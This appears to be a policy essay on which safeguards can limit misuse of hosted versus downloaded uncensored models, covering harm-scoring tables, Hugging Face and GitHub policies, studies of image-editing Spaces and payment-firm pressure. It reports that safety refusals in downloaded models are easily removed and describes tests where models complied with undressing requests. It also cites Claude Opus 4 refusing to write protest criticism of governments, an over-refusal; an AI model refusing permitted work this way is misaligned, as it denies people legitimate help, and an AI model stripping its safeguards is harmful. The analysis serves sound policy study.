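The most important question for downloaded models is whether a harm depends on rare knowledge that a filter can find in the training data and that users can't easily get elsewhere. So far, the only safeguard that has lasted in these models is not having the knowledge at all. For hosted models, it matters more whether the same ability has benign uses and whether harmful requests can be recognised. Users can't alter a hosted model's weights, so even shallow refusals keep working until someone finds a jailbreak.

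The scores below are judgements based on the evidence about each harm, not measurements. Biological weapons are included for contrast.

| Harm | Needs rare knowledge | Findable in training data | Few benign uses | Recognisable without context | Hard to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | No | Not applicable | No | Rarely | No |
| Hateful text | No | Not applicable | Partly | Often | No |
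| Sexual text about children | No | Not applicable | Yes | Usually | No |
| Fraud | No | Not applicable | No | Rarely | No |
| Hacking | Partly | Partly | No | Sometimes | Partly |
| Help with deepfakes | No | Not applicable | No | Sometimes | No |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Often | Partly |

The next table gives the result for each harm, rated by how much a safeguard in the weights could reduce it.

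| Harm | Hosted model | Downloaded model | Better or additional place to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Low, because requests resemble ordinary political writing | Very low, because any fluent model can write it | Social platforms and news editors |
| Hateful text | Moderate, because slurs and threats are often obvious | Low, because refusals are easy to undo | Social platforms, and the police for threats |
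| Sexual text about children | High, because few honest users need it | Low, because refusals are easy to undo | Hosting sites and role-play applications |
| Fraud | Low, because a scam email looks like an honest one | Very low, for the same reason | Email providers and banks |
| Hacking | Moderate, because defenders make similar requests | Low so far, because attack and defence share knowledge | Software updates and hosting sites |
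| Help with deepfakes | Low for scripts and code, high if the chatbot makes the picture | Very low for scripts and code | Image generators and the applications built on them |
| Biological weapons | High, because many requests are recognisable | Moderate, because filtering adds to the cost of misuse | Restricted access to the most sensitive data |

### Reasons for the scores

Disinformation meets none of the criteria. Stricter refusals would also block people whom nobody wants to stop. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested how models handle political criticism. In one exchange, Claude Opus 4 declined to write material criticising governments for use in protests, partly because it might put individuals at risk. A propagandist refused this way can use another model, but a protester may take the refusal as a sign that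 the request was improper.

Hateful text is easier to reduce on a hosted model because requests for slurs or threats are often easy to recognize, though moderators sometimes need the same material. Cleaning the training data won't solve the problem for downloaded models, as Li and colleagues' experiment shows.

The difference in how well refusals work on hosted and downloaded models is largest for sexual text about children. A hosted model can refuse nearly all of it without affecting many honest users, apart from some researchers, lawyers and survivors who write about abuse. On a downloaded model, users can undo this refusal as easily as any other. Developers should keep abuse material out of the training data in any case, but this probably wouldn't remove the ability to write such text, because a model can combine things it learned separately.

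Fraud scores badly for both kinds of model, since a bank has to send messages about suspicious payments and a scammer copies them.

The score for hacking is the least certain, and it depends on the level of skill involved. Ordinary phishing kits and old exploits are widely documented. Finding a new flaw in a browser takes rare skill, but that skill is largely careful code reading, which programmers also want from a model. A filter that removed it would make the model a worse programmer. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic tested a leading Chinese open-weight model, which wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed, so the developer's refusals did nothing to limit what a modified copy could do.

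A chatbot that generates images can refuse to make a deepfake that undresses somebody, because the request is easy to recognise. Refusal is harder for a text model asked to write a script, because the script's intended use is usually unclear from the request.

Biological weapons meet more of the criteria than any other harm in the table, although many of the facts are in published papers and vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. Even here, filtering only makes misuse harder, mainly because people have to find the missing text elsewhere. Misinformation, offensive content and deepfakes, the three harms people most often associate with uncensored models, are therefore among the hardest to reduce by limiting what a downloadable model can do.

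### Hosting sites

A hosting site can't take back models that people have already downloaded, and copies often remain available after the original is removed. But it controls how easily the next person finds an uncensored model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is very different.

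Hugging Face's written policy bans models designed for hacking and states that clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

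The ban doesn't cover most uncensored models, because they weren't obviously designed for hacking. The duty to minimise risk is broader because it concerns what a model could produce, and read literally it would cover almost every uncensored text model. Yet Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models that were on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The company didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one model advertised for cyberattacks and left others up.

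Hugging Face can act on a model that users have flagged as high risk without deleting it. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists four options: making the model less visible in feeds, asking the owner to control who gets access, asking the owner to make it private, or disabling it. Controlled access would suit security testers who can explain why they need an uncensored model. It would be less effective if users only had to tick a box to get access.

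Much of the process begins with a complaint. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The uploader can reply there, but anyone watching also learns that the model may soon be removed, which gives them a reason to copy it. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says that Hugging Face prefers users and uploaders to resolve conflicts together and intervenes "only when necessary". This approach suits a dispute about a mislabelled dataset but works badly when the people harmed, such as the targets of a scam, don't use the site and will never see the model.

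Hugging Face could find uncensored models without waiting for complaints. Lin and colleagues found most of theirs automatically, and the company has better records than they did. Deciding which models to restrict would be harder, because a rule against all uncensored models would restrict thousands made for adult fiction in order to reach a few hundred marketed as attack tools.

GitHub has a more workable test for some kinds of content. Its policy on synthetic media covers sexual material about minors, violent extremist content and intimate images made without consent. To decide whether a project breaks the rules, GitHub considers how the project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says, what it links to, and what support its maintainers give. If the same test were applied to models, a model advertised as able to write working ransomware would break the rules, but one with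 the same weights offered for writing horror stories would not. Uploaders could respond by toning down their descriptions, but that would at least make the models harder for unskilled criminals to find. GitHub's ban on sexualised depictions of minors also explicitly includes "textual fantasies", so its staff don't have to decide whether fiction counts.

### Applications and image generators

A company can control an application that runs on its own computers much more easily than a file people download. Hugging Face offers both. Its 1.5 million "Spaces" are small web applications that let visitors try a model in a browser for free.

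Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task. They used a language model to read the code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed evidence of checking the results, and none checked the requests. The researchers then gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress that person, and seven complied.

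To find out what people ask for, researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 50, concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

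Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum, because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual content. It could also be too high, because every request failed and some people may have tried several wordings, each counted separately. An AI model sorted the requests, though the researchers checked part of its work. Whatever the exact share, a working filter on this service would have stopped hundreds of abusive requests in a week without anyone having to alter a model's weights.

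The host could check for such filters itself. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether an application can produce non-consensual intimate images. The EU's new ban on undressing tools also covers AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images, which gives companies another reason to use a test like this.

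Operators of role-play websites for adults can also filter out sexual text about children before it reaches users, even if the model doesn't refuse to write it. The main obstacle is that operators may be unwilling to do so, which makes this a matter for regulators and the companies that operators depend on.

### Payment firms and platforms

Payment firms are among those companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that in 2025 a large site for sharing image models banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users had a short time before the deletions, so they organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still there more than a week after 404 Media's report.

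The ban may still have been a partial success. At the end of 2024 the original site had over 34,000 models labelled as celebrities, so most of them did not reappear in that collection, though people may have kept copies elsewhere. The ban also ended easy access on the site where most users had been looking. Payment firms have no such influence over hobbyists who upload models for free, and they can also cut off lawful erotica to avoid the whole subject.

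Social platforms are better placed than a model or its host to reduce disinformation and harassment. A model that writes one angry post about a politician cannot detect whether it is the only one or the first of five hundred. If all five hundred come from accounts created on the same afternoon, the platform can see that and remove them without judging who or what wrote the text. The same check works on posts from an uncensored model, an ordinary chatbot or paid commenters.
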